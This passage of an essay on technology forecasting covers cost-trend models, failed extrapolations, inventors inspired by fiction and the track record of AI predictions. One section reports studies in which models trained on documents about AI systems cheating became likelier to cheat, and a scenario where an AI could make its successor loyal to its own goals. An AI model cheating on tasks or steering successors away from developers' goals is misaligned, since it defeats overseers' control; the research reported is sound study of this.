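Because this model uses logarithms, equal steps are equal percentage changes. Shocks have lasting effects in the model. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive, the next forecast starts from the higher price. But a forecaster who draws a straight line through the data expects the price to return to that line.

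Farmer and Lafond then made 6,391 hindcasts, looking up to 20 years ahead. Each used only the previous five yearly changes in cost. In the model, the average squared error is roughly proportional to

h + h²/m

where h is the forecast horizon in years and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the second from misjudging the average rate of change. With m at 5, the formula gives 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 100 for one 20 years ahead, so the typical error roughly triples. With 16 yearly changes instead of five, the 100 drops to 45, which cuts the typical error by about a third.

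The actual errors were larger for forecasts further ahead and smaller for those based on longer records, much as the formula implies. But the squared errors were about twice as large as expected, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this.

"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" probably makes forecasting look easier than it is, because it excludes 13 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, whose full records showed no clear improvement. A forecaster halfway through the period wouldn't have known which ones to exclude. Keeping nuclear power would have been an expensive mistake, since its cost in the United States rose by a factor of two or three.

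### A worked example: solar panels

In 2013 solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes in price, with an average fall of 0.10 in the logarithm and a typical deviation from that average of 0.15. The central forecast for 2023 is therefore

$0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10) = $0.30

For the error, h is 10 and m is 33, so h + h²/m is about 13. Multiplying the square root of 13 by 0.15 gives a typical error of 0.54 in the logarithm. The correction for runs of good and bad years raises this to 0.73, and e^0.73 is about 2.1. The price should therefore have about two chances in three of landing between half and double the central forecast. The same calculation for other years gives these ranges, in 2013 dollars per watt:

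| Year | Central forecast | Two chances in three | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.31 to $0.80 | $0.20 to $1.25 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.15 to $0.62 | $0.07 to $1.26 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.05 to $0.42 | $0.02 to $1.13 |

Even with the expected progress, there is about a 5% chance that panels will cost more in 2030 than they did in 2013. The forecast for 2023 was fairly accurate. Terzi and Nicoli put the price that year at $0.31, or roughly $0.24 in 2013 dollars.

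Farmer and Lafond had much less success extending the trend in solar energy use. They projected that, if solar kept growing at the rate it was then, it would supply a fifth of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and a smaller share of all energy. They gave no error range for this projection and warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from its trend. But the International Energy Agency's optimistic scenario, in which solar panels would not reach 16% of electricity until 2050, now looks too slow.

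### Curves against experts

Jing Meng and colleagues, in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), tested whether experts could forecast costs better than Moore's and Wright's laws. For six energy technologies, they compared actual 2019 costs with experts' earlier estimates and with forecasts made using versions of the two laws. The laws' forecast ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The laws' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre.

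Both methods predicted costs that were too high for five of the six technologies. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that one reason may be that experts risk being laughed at if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar power costs have fallen that fast. That doesn't explain the formulas' errors, which probably arose because governments had begun to support clean energy much more strongly.

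This test is small, covering six related technologies over at most ten years, when policy pushed all of them the same way. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite bias in their hindcasts, where progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. Neither result justifies routinely making forecasts more optimistic or more pessimistic. The experts' ranges were too narrow, which is easier to correct for. Kahn and Wiener were similarly overconfident in the 1960s.

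### How extended trends fail

The simplest way for a projection to fail is for the trend to stop. In *Future Shock*, Toffler argued that human travel was speeding up so fast that the line on a graph would leap off the page. Resilience's *Re-Reading Future Shock 50 Years On* (2020), by the futurist Andrew Curry, lists Toffler's figures. Steam trains reached 100 miles an hour in the 1880s, aeroplanes reached 400 in 1938, and by the 1960s astronauts were orbiting at 18,000. If speed had kept doubling as quickly as it did between 1938 and the first orbital flight in 1961, people would have passed the speed of light in about 2025. Jet airliners cruised at 550 to 600 miles an hour in the late 1950s, and today's are no faster.

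Curry objects that Toffler compared vehicles that do different jobs, a train full of passengers and a space capsule. He also thinks Toffler mistook the steep part of an S-curve for a permanent condition. An S-curve starts out exponential and levels off as it nears a limit. In its simplest form, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the limit has been used up. At 1% of the limit, the growth rate is only 1% lower than at the start, which is too small a change to see on a chart, yet fewer than seven doublings remain.

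In other cases the trend continues but stops bringing the benefit people wanted from it. For decades, smaller transistors meant faster chips. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. If engineers reduce a transistor's voltage along with its size, a chip can switch faster without producing more heat per square millimetre. Around 2005 this "Dennard scaling" broke down, because at lower voltages the transistors leaked too much current.

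Intel's fastest Pentium 4 of 2004 had 125 million transistors on 112 square millimetres and ran at 3.8 gigahertz (billion cycles a second). Apple's M1 of 2020 was about the same size and had 16 billion transistors, but it ran at 3.2 gigahertz. Transistor density had kept doubling about every two years. If clock speed had also kept growing at its 1990 to 2004 rate, it would have reached roughly 870 gigahertz. The M1 was still a far better chip, because it did more in each cycle and had eight processor cores. But programs that must run their steps in order sped up by much less than the number of transistors grew. A similar gap could open between the length of task that AI models can complete, which the evaluation group METR tracks, and how useful they are at work.

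A forecaster can also get the present rate wrong. In 2001, Kurzweil put the yearly gain in life expectancy at more than twice the American figure of 0.2 years, and he expected the gain to more than double within a decade. Doubling the true rate would have given only 0.4 years per year. The rate didn't accelerate, and American life expectancy rose by about a year and a half between 2001 and 2011.

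The faster worldwide rate was also a poor guide to how long people could live, because much of it came from preventing early deaths. Suppose everyone who survives infancy lives to 75. Cutting infant deaths from 10% to 1% raises life expectancy by nearly seven years, but eliminating the remaining 1% adds only nine months. Further gains would have to come from keeping old people alive longer, which is harder.

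Finally, a machine may work but attract too few buyers. Forecasters who expected supersonic travel to become normal were right about the engineering but wrong about demand. Concorde began carrying passengers at twice the speed of sound in 1976 and flew from London to New York in about three and a half hours. Airlines had taken options on more than 70, but only British Airways and Air France ever flew it, with 14 aircraft between them, and they retired it in 2003. It carried about 100 people and burned far more fuel per passenger than a jumbo jet, and most countries would not allow sonic booms over land.

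Moon bases failed at an earlier stage. Astronauts landed on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972, so a small base was a plausible next step. But NASA's share of federal spending fell from about 4.4% in 1966 to about 1% in 1975. Terzi and Nicoli show that the cost of reaching orbit, in 2024 dollars, fell from $87,000 a kilogram in 1960 to around $20,000 in the early 1970s. It rose slightly when NASA gave up its giant Saturn V rocket, then hardly changed until the early 1990s. If the cost had kept falling at the pace of the 1960s, it would have reached about $650 by 2000, but it was still $3,868 in 2025.

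### Is the curve enough?

People who extend trends and people who study how technologies work disagree about what went wrong in such cases. Farmer and Lafond used no information about how any of their technologies worked. They accept that each technology has its own history and that trends sometimes break. But their data already included such breaks, which were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. They also note that experts, who knew the history of nuclear power very well, for decades underestimated its cost in the United States by a factor of about three.

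The opposite view is that a trend is only as reliable as whatever produces it. Chip engineers could foresee the end of Dennard scaling because they knew about the leaking current. They could not have predicted it from past clock speeds alone. Albright combines the two approaches, advising forecasters to look for sustained trends but also explaining why those in computing lasted. As computers got cheaper, more people could afford to experiment with them, which led to further improvements.

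Wright's law includes a little of the mechanism, since it ties progress to production, but forecasters must still predict production. The yearly payload sent into orbit grew by about 4% a year from 2000 to 2019 and has grown by 31% a year since 2020. The rate of learning can change as well. Each doubling of payload cut launch costs by 17% during the Cold War and by 44% afterwards, when private companies began to compete. *The structure of technological learning*, which studies machines that make hydrogen from water, shows that even a fixed learning rate can give quite different forecasts, depending on who learns from whom. Suppose manufacturers have made 1,000 machines of each of two designs, then make 2,000 more of the first. If each doubling of experience cuts costs by 20%, the first design's cost falls by 20% when manufacturers apply the lessons from each design to both, but by 30% when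 they don't.

The evidence favours starting with the curve and using the mechanism to look for limits. Farmer and Lafond do this with coal. Power stations convert about a third of coal's energy into electricity, so even doubling that would only match the improvement solar panels make in about seven and a half years. Knowing the mechanism also helps when a technology is too new to have a record. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be adapted to each site, instead of guessing its future cost. Researchers then look up how fast similar technologies have improved. When they tested this on solar and wind power, 83% to 100% of the actual costs overlapped with the projected ranges.

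### Checking a plotted trend

Suppose a futurist's book contains a chart of household robot prices. The price falls from $100,000 in 2018 to $25,000 in 2026, and a dotted line continues down to $1,000 in 2040. (The figures are invented.) A reader can test this projection in a few minutes.

The first step is to redo the arithmetic. The price halved twice in eight years, or once every four years. Getting from $25,000 to $1,000 requires about 4.6 more halvings, which would take until about 2045 at that pace, so the author has assumed, without saying so, that progress will speed up.

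The record is also short. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, misjudging the rate adds as much error as later shocks do when the forecast covers as many years as the record, and more when it covers a longer period. This chart uses eight years of data to forecast 14 years ahead, so it needs a wide error range, not just a single line.

Next, the reader should check what each point represents. If the robot of 2018 could climb stairs and the robot of 2026 only vacuums floors, the chart compares two different products instead of tracking the price of one. Price may also be the wrong quantity to chart, because a buyer wants a robot that can do the washing-up, and price doesn't measure that.

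Under Wright's law, if the price falls 20% with each doubling of total production, a 25-fold fall takes more than 14 doublings. If manufacturers have made 50,000 robots so far, they would have to make and sell about 1.1 billion. The motors, batteries and metal also set a minimum price, which the reader can estimate from what those parts cost today. If the parts alone cost $3,000, the price has to level off well above $1,000, and the author has to explain why a billion households would buy a robot at the higher price.

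## Allowing for stories and forecasts that shape what gets built

A chart like that one can affect the price it predicts. If manufacturers believe that household robots will cost $1,000 by 2040, and build factories on that assumption, robots may get cheaper partly because of the chart. In 1948 the American sociologist Robert Merton named this a "self-fulfilling prophecy". His example was a sound bank that fails because a rumour of its failure leads everybody to withdraw their money. The rumour comes true, but that doesn't show that whoever started it knew anything about banking.

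Predictions and stories can affect what people build. A reader may spend a career on a problem they read about, an investor may pay for the work, an industry may adopt a forecast as its target, or a designer may copy a device from a film. An engineer who became fascinated by Mars after reading a novel at sixteen may build something the novelist never described, while a designer who copies a gadget may reproduce little except its shape. A prediction is likely to make its own date come true only if people who can meet that date treat it as a deadline.

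Most of the evidence comes from inventors recalling, often decades later, what they read when they were young.

### Szilard and *The World Set Free*

Szilard read Wells's novel in Berlin in 1932. He later said that it had made a very great impression on him, but that he took it for fiction and did not wonder whether such things could happen. He began to wonder in September 1933, when he read a newspaper report of Rutherford's "moonshine" speech. By his own account, the idea came to him as he crossed a London street. If each atom of some element split when a neutron hit it, and released two neutrons, those could split two more atoms, and so on. (Restricted Data, a blog on nuclear history, notes that there are disputes about this story.)

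The physicist Herbert Anderson, who worked with Szilard on early uranium experiments, gives Wells more credit. His "simple, albeit incomplete" explanation of what prepared Szilard to invent the chain reaction is that Szilard had read Wells. Szilard's own account suggests a narrower influence. He learned from the novel what would follow if the physics worked, but not the physics itself. He applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He said he knew what the chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells.

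He also used the novel to try to interest a possible backer. In his correspondence with Britain's General Electric Company (1934), he recommended a few pages of Wells to its head, Sir Hugo Hirst, as holiday reading. Szilard joked that it was all moonshine, but thought the writers might prove more accurate than the scientists about industrial uses. That summer, the company's laboratory rejected his method for making radioactive substances as neither new nor practical.

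Szilard then spent years looking for a suitable element. He suspected beryllium and later investigated indium, but neither was suitable. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he heard that Otto Hahn had split uranium in Berlin, and, as he recalls in *The Intellectual Migration*, everything Wells had predicted "appeared suddenly real to me". Wells may have influenced how Szilard reacted to the news, but the novel could not change how many neutrons uranium releases when it splits. If there had been too few, nobody could have built the bomb.

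The novel's date of 1933 looks like luck. Szilard had his idea that year because Rutherford gave a speech.

### The rocket pioneers

Robert Goddard, who launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, read H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* in the *Boston Post* as a schoolboy. According to the Library of Congress (2022), the newspaper had moved the invasion to Massachusetts, where the Martians landed in Concord and advanced on Boston through Lexington. In a letter for Wells's sixty-sixth birthday, Goddard told him that after reading the story he had decided that "high altitude research" was "the most fascinating problem in existence" (quoted in Flint and Flint, *Goddard, Robert Hutchings*).

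Goddard dated his decision to 19 October 1899, when he climbed a cherry tree and imagined a device that could rise to Mars. According to Clark University's *Oct. 19, 1899* (2019), his diary for that day mentions trimming the tree, but he didn't describe the vision until 1927. Still, he mentioned the anniversary in his diary almost every year, so the day clearly mattered to him.

The device he imagined in the tree, a weight whirling around a shaft, could never have worked. American Heritage's *God Pity A One-Dream Man* (2025) recounts that he built wooden models of it, which failed, and began to suspect that Newton's laws might be right after all. In March 1906 he wrote in his diary that space navigation was "a physical impossibility". He changed his mind in 1909, after calculating that chemical fuel would be enough if a rocket used about 50% of the fuel's energy instead of the usual 5%. He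 then considered burning hydrogen with oxygen.

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, had already published the same combination in 1903. In an introduction from 1911–12, translated in his *Selected Works* (2006), he says he thinks the idea first came from Jules Verne. He adds that his desires would have led to nothing without science, and that he had dreamed of a place without gravity before he read any books. He describes invention as fantasy, then calculation, then execution, and places his own work in the calculation stage.

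Neither man copied the launch method of the author who inspired him. Verne's travellers leave for the Moon in a shell fired from an enormous cannon, and Wells's Martians are also shot to Earth from a gun. Tsiolkovsky calculated that a nearly instantaneous explosion would crush a vehicle and everything in it, so he needed an engine that burned for minutes. Verne and Wells helped draw people to spaceflight, but those people chose the rocket because of the physics.

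Readers also hear mainly from people who were drawn into a field by fiction and succeeded in it. In *The First Men in the Moon* (1901), Wells sent his heroes into space with a material that blocks gravity. Anyone who spent a career looking for that material failed, and nobody asked them which novels had inspired them.

Goddard's fame brought him money indirectly. In 1929 one of his rockets came down 158 feet from its stand, and reporters thought it had exploded on its way to the Moon. The aviator Charles Lindbergh read about the accident, visited Goddard, and persuaded the philanthropist Daniel Guggenheim to pay $25,000 for the first year of a four-year programme. Even so, none of Goddard's rockets rose above 9,000 feet, while the German army, which had far more money and people, sent a V-2 nearly 60 miles up in 1942.

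### Martin Cooper's two stories

Martin Cooper led the Motorola team that built the first handheld mobile phone, and made the first public call with it on 3 April 1973. Many people have heard that he got the idea from Captain Kirk's communicator in *Star Trek*. Cooper endorsed this story in the 2005 television film *How William Shatner Changed the World*.

Cooper has since taken it back. In Good Times' *Cell Phone Inventor Martin Cooper on How His Technology Changed the World*, he calls it "one of the mistakes I made" and says he didn't argue with the film-makers' premise. Engineers had already been working on cellular telephones for years when *Star Trek* first aired in 1966. Cooper now points instead to the two-way radio that the comic-strip detective Dick Tracy wore on his wrist. In Inventors Digest's *Marty Cooper recalls his first portable cellphone call*, he says Motorola's engineers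 had wanted to shrink a radio to that size ever since they built handheld sets for the police.

The correction is more believable than the original story because it fits the dates and spoils a popular anecdote. The Dick Tracy comic strip may have suggested how small a radio should be, but it doesn't explain why the phone appeared in 1973. Cooper says Motorola would not have started on cellular phones if AT&T, then the American telephone monopoly, had not planned to take over the business. Otherwise, he thinks, it might have been years before anybody built one. His team designed and built the phone in about three months because it had to be ready for a demonstration.

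### Film props and industry targets

David Kirby, who studies how scientists advise film-makers, calls a device that works within a film's story a "diegetic prototype". The characters need the device, it looks safe and it breaks down only if the plot requires it, so viewers may come to want one. In a 2010 paper, Kirby argues that some scientists and engineers deliberately use films to create demand and attract funding.

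One of his examples is *Minority Report* (2002), in which a detective sorts through video by moving his gloved hands in the air. John Underkoffler, who had worked on computer interfaces at MIT, designed the system for the film and gave it a consistent language of gestures, as he would have for a real product. He later co-founded a company that sold a working version. The film's resemblance to the product shows very little foresight, since the same man designed both. Most office workers still use a mouse and keyboard. Gesturing in the air for a full working day would tire their arms, a problem that doesn't arise in a scene lasting a few minutes.

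Moore's law is a better example of a forecast that became a target, and Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. A new generation of chips needs machines, chemicals and design software from dozens of companies, all ready at about the same time. In the early 1990s the American chip industry began publishing a roadmap of how small transistors should be in each coming year and which technical problems engineers had to solve first. Companies from other countries joined at the end of the decade, and the roadmap continued until 2016. A lens maker could use it to decide when the next lens had to be ready, and a chip maker that fell behind it could expect to lose customers.

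So the industry kept to Moore's law for decades partly because it had agreed to, but agreeing on a target did not guarantee that companies could meet it. The 2001 edition of the roadmap expected parts of a processor to run at more than 11 gigahertz by 2010. Companies had the same reasons to meet that target, but heat and leaking current kept most processors below 4 gigahertz.

### Shane Legg and Kurzweil

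Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, in 2010. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he formed his beliefs about AI timelines around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He took from it that computing power and the quantity of data would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. He reasoned that finding learning methods that could use them would therefore become increasingly valuable, and that in the 2020s people would be able to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He concluded that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and told TIME he had not changed his mind since.

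The forecast he published in 2011 was slightly different. It was a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates, with a mean of 2028 and a peak in 2025. If he measured from 2011, it gave even odds of arrival by about 2027. He has since become more precise about what he expects. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that the date now refers to an AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects an AI that covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories, three to six years later.

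Legg credits the book for his forecast, and the forecast probably helped lead him to co-found DeepMind, since few people would have started a business in 2010 to build something they expected in 2100. The company also found one of its first investors, Peter Thiel, through Kurzweil's circle. Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis got to know Thiel at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference Kurzweil had helped to found, where they both spoke.

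It is harder to say how much difference this made to the arrival of AI. Legg told Patel that DeepMind had sped things up, perhaps "a bit", but that the field was much larger than one company and that several people often had the same good ideas at about the same time. He pointed out that ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that attracted a lot of investment to the field, came from outside DeepMind.

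Legg's forecast derives from Kurzweil's book, so his 2028 and Kurzweil's 2029 shouldn't count as two independent estimates. Legg improved the argument by relying on training with large amounts of data instead of on copying the brain. But if Kurzweil was wrong about how fast computing would grow, Legg probably made the same mistake.

### Stories that AI models read

Language models learn from text that includes novels about murderous computers and essays on how AI might deceive people. A model might learn from these how an AI behaves, and then behave that way itself. In January 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported a first test of this idea. They trained a model on invented documents that discussed AI systems cheating on their tasks but didn't show how to cheat, and the model became more likely to cheat. Further training of the kind companies normally use removed the worst of the behaviour.

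In a larger experiment, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Pretraining*) trained four fairly small models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One learned from ordinary text, and another from ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, about 1% of the text was invented documents in which AI systems behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). Some of these documents were science fiction passages and film plots, but others imitated news articles, lectures and research papers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction.

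They then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with one acceptable and one harmful action. In one scenario, based on a passage from AI 2027, an AI designing its successor can make that successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The added documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

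| Training text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. Extra documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate by only six points, to about what random choice would give, and made no difference to the other scenarios. The second row is better evidence that existing writing about AI does some harm, though the filter removed over 9% of the documents and may have changed other things too.

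Tice and colleagues then trained all four models in the same way to be helpful and safe. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on accounts of well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra accounts of bad behaviour now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Bad examples had a lasting effect only in versions where they came late in the original training.

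These models were far less capable than current ones, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. Still, someone who forecasts that AI systems will deceive their makers can no longer assume that the forecast won't affect those systems. If the systems do turn out to be deceptive, the forecast may have contributed a little.

### Warnings that work, and warnings that backfire

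A warning can fail as a prediction because people listened to it. In June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. He asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether this could happen, and heard a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought. The next year he signed a directive on the security of government computers. Nobody has started a war this way since, but it is hard to give the film much credit for that, because nobody knows how likely such a war was.

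The millennium bug is easier to judge. In the 1990s programmers warned that software that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. That could mean the repairs worked or the danger was small. Italy had prepared much less than the United States but also had few serious failures, which suggests that the most alarming forecasts were exaggerated. However, Italians used a lot of software that American companies had already repaired.

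A fair score treats a warning as a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts. If people did act, the forecast usually has to stay unresolved, unless there is somewhere like Italy for comparison. The author should also be able to name who acted and what they changed, because otherwise anyone who predicted a disaster that didn't happen could claim to have prevented it.

Warnings can also hasten what they describe. Szilard knew from Wells what atomic bombs might do, and in 1939 he tried to persuade other physicists to keep their results secret. When that failed, he drafted the letter in which Einstein alerted President Roosevelt, because he feared that Germany would build a bomb. Legg says he worried about AI safety long before he co-founded DeepMind. Patel suggested to him that companies founded to make AI safer might mainly have sped up its arrival, and Legg agreed that DeepMind had accelerated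 AI's capabilities.

### Scoring a prediction that had readers

Suppose a novelist describes ten devices and engineers later build five of them, but got the idea for two of the five from the novel. A reader who wants to predict how many devices in the novelist's next book will be built can use the full hit rate of 50%, provided that the next book inspires engineers as much as this one did. To judge how well the novelist understood technology, it is better to leave those two out, since nobody knows whether engineers would have built them anyway. That leaves three hits out of eight, or about 38%.

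A device should be excluded only if its inventor read the story before starting work and the project depended on it in a way that a competitor's plans or existing research wouldn't explain. An inventor's fond memory of the story isn't enough. By this test, *Star Trek* played no part in the invention of the mobile phone. Wells did influence Goddard's career, although Tsiolkovsky's work suggests that somebody would have proposed the liquid-fuelled rocket anyway.

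Dates need a stricter test. A published date becomes more likely to come true if the people who can meet it organise their work around it, as chip makers did with the roadmap. Several AI companies are now trying to build human-level AI as fast as they can, so forecasts of its arrival are partly statements of intent. Their determination affects how much they spend and how many people they hire, but not how much computing the task requires or whether present methods are enough.

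## Checking the record of predictions about AI

People were predicting when intelligent machines would arrive long before companies were racing to build them. Most of the early dates were much too soon, which gave AI forecasting a bad reputation that it still has. Since about 2021, forecasters have scored predictions more carefully and found that those about what AI systems can do were more often too late than too early.

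### Turing, Simon, Minsky and Dreyfus

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test that Kapor and Kurzweil later bet on, and predicted when a computer would pass an easy version of it. He believed that in about fifty years a computer with about 10^9 bits of storage (about 125 megabytes) would do so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions. He got the hardware right, since an ordinary home computer in 2000 had roughly that much memory, but no program passed that year.

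The machine had to fool the judge only 30% of the time. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, managed 23% in Jones and Bergen's experiment, so the test was not very hard. Turing seems to have known this, because he said in a BBC radio discussion in 1952 that a machine would need at least 100 years to stand a chance with no questions barred. He was too optimistic about the easier test, but his estimate for the harder one now looks too late, since forecasters expect Kurzweil to win his bet.

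Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who helped to found AI research, made several predictions in a 1957 speech written with Allen Newell. He said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics admired. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 40 years after the speech. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996. If that counts as an important theorem, the theorem prediction took almost as long. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do, but they still can't do some jobs, such as repairing a boiler.

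In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who ran AI research at MIT, as saying that within three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him. But his prediction in a 1967 book wasn't much more cautious. He wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

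The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such claims in a 1965 paper for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that researchers had mistaken a few early successes for the first steps towards intelligence, and that their progress would soon stall. Progress did stall, and in the 1970s the British and American governments cut their funding. Dreyfus was less accurate about chess. He pointed out that no program could play even amateur chess, and argued that good players notice what matters on the board instead of searching through possible moves, so a machine that could only search would run into a limit. An MIT program beat him in 1967, and thirty years later Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through moves. Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of his day and had never said that computers couldn't play chess. He was probably right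 about how people play, but a machine didn't have to play the same way to win.

These predictions are famous because they failed so badly, so they are a poor sample of what researchers believed. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when machines would reach human level. Nearly all of them said twenty years, fifty years or more than fifty, in roughly equal numbers. Those who said fifty were predicting 2022, a much better guess than Minsky's.

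### Ninety-five predicted dates

Armstrong, who organised the gradings of Kurzweil's predictions, had already published a broader study with Kaj Sotala in 2012. They used 257 statements about AI from 1950 onwards, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these dates were between 15 and 25 years after the prediction was made, so people in different decades had predicted much the same wait. Twenty years is convenient for a forecaster because it is soon enough to interest an audience, but far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check.

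Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular joke, known as the Maes–Garreau law, that futurists always predict a great invention will arrive just in time for them to enjoy it. They estimated how long each predictor could expect to live and compared this with the predicted date. If the law were true, the dates would cluster shortly before the predictors' expected deaths. They did not, so this collection doesn't support explaining away an early date by the author's age.

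Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predicted dates looked just like those of non-experts, and like past predictions that had already failed, but the comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column about how each person arrived at a date, where one possible entry was "expert authority". That entry seems to have covered both experts who trusted their intuition and outsiders who cited experts, while an expert who built a model was counted as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

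When AI Impacts sorted the same people by occupation, it found that researchers working specifically on general AI gave earlier dates for human-level AI than other AI researchers did, and that futurists were about as optimistic as the general AI researchers. This doesn't show who was right. People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to work on it, or to write a book about it, than people who expect it in 200 years.

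The collection as a whole has the same weakness, since people with no date in mind don't publish one. The clustering is also weaker evidence against the dates than it first seems. Anyone who said "twenty years" in 1965 was wrong, but anyone who said it in 2010 meant 2030, a date many people who follow AI closely would now accept.

### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey avoids some of this bias by asking people who would not otherwise have made a prediction. Since 2016 Grace and her colleagues have surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. They ask when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* records 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

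The combined answer was 2061 in 2016. In 2022 it was 2059, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). Because the date had hardly moved, the expected wait had shortened from 45 years to 37. A forecast should behave this way when nothing surprising happens, rather than always staying twenty years away. In October 2023, after ChatGPT came out, the combined answer was 2047, about 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts summed up the 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

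AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says that almost all the questions were the same as in the earlier surveys, so a change of wording can't explain the 13-year jump in the estimate. A change in the sample might explain part of it, since the 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two. But if one year's news can move an estimate that far, readers shouldn't treat it as accurate to within a decade.

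The answers to another question give more reason to doubt the dates. The researchers also estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 they put this at 2116, 69 years later than their date for every task. But an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do everything a surgeon does can do a surgeon's job. The researchers may have pictured things a computer could do when asked about "tasks" and a hospital when asked about "occupations". A newspaper could have used the same survey to support the headline "AI experts expect human-level AI in 2047" or one that gave the date as 2116.

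Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that even the combined date depends on the analysts' judgement. Respondents gave only a few pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2060. The analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers to estimate the probabilities for other years, then combine thousands of these curves into one, and there is more than one reasonable way to do each step.

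### Milestones, and the mathematics of 2026

The surveys' predictions about particular tasks are easier to check, and on the whole their record is respectable. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to do better than people at translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026, driving a truck by 2027, working in a shop by 2031 and writing a bestseller by 2049. Their date for translation was about right, and language models were writing good school essays by 2023, three years early. Trucks had begun to carry freight without a driver on one Texas motorway by 2025, but that is well short of driving better than people in general. Machines do not yet do a shop assistant's whole job better than a person does.

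Forecasters did much worse on mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that a December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which an American institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow. By October AI had also solved hundreds of less famous open problems.

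*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025)*, co-written by Tetlock, put a similar question to a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and government. Their median forecast gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. This was an easier target because substantial help was enough. The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

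One surprising event doesn't show that a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance was badly calibrated. One way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one. If the event happens, a 10% forecast scores (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. If it doesn't happen, the 10% forecast scores 0.01. A forecaster's score therefore means little until it covers many questions.

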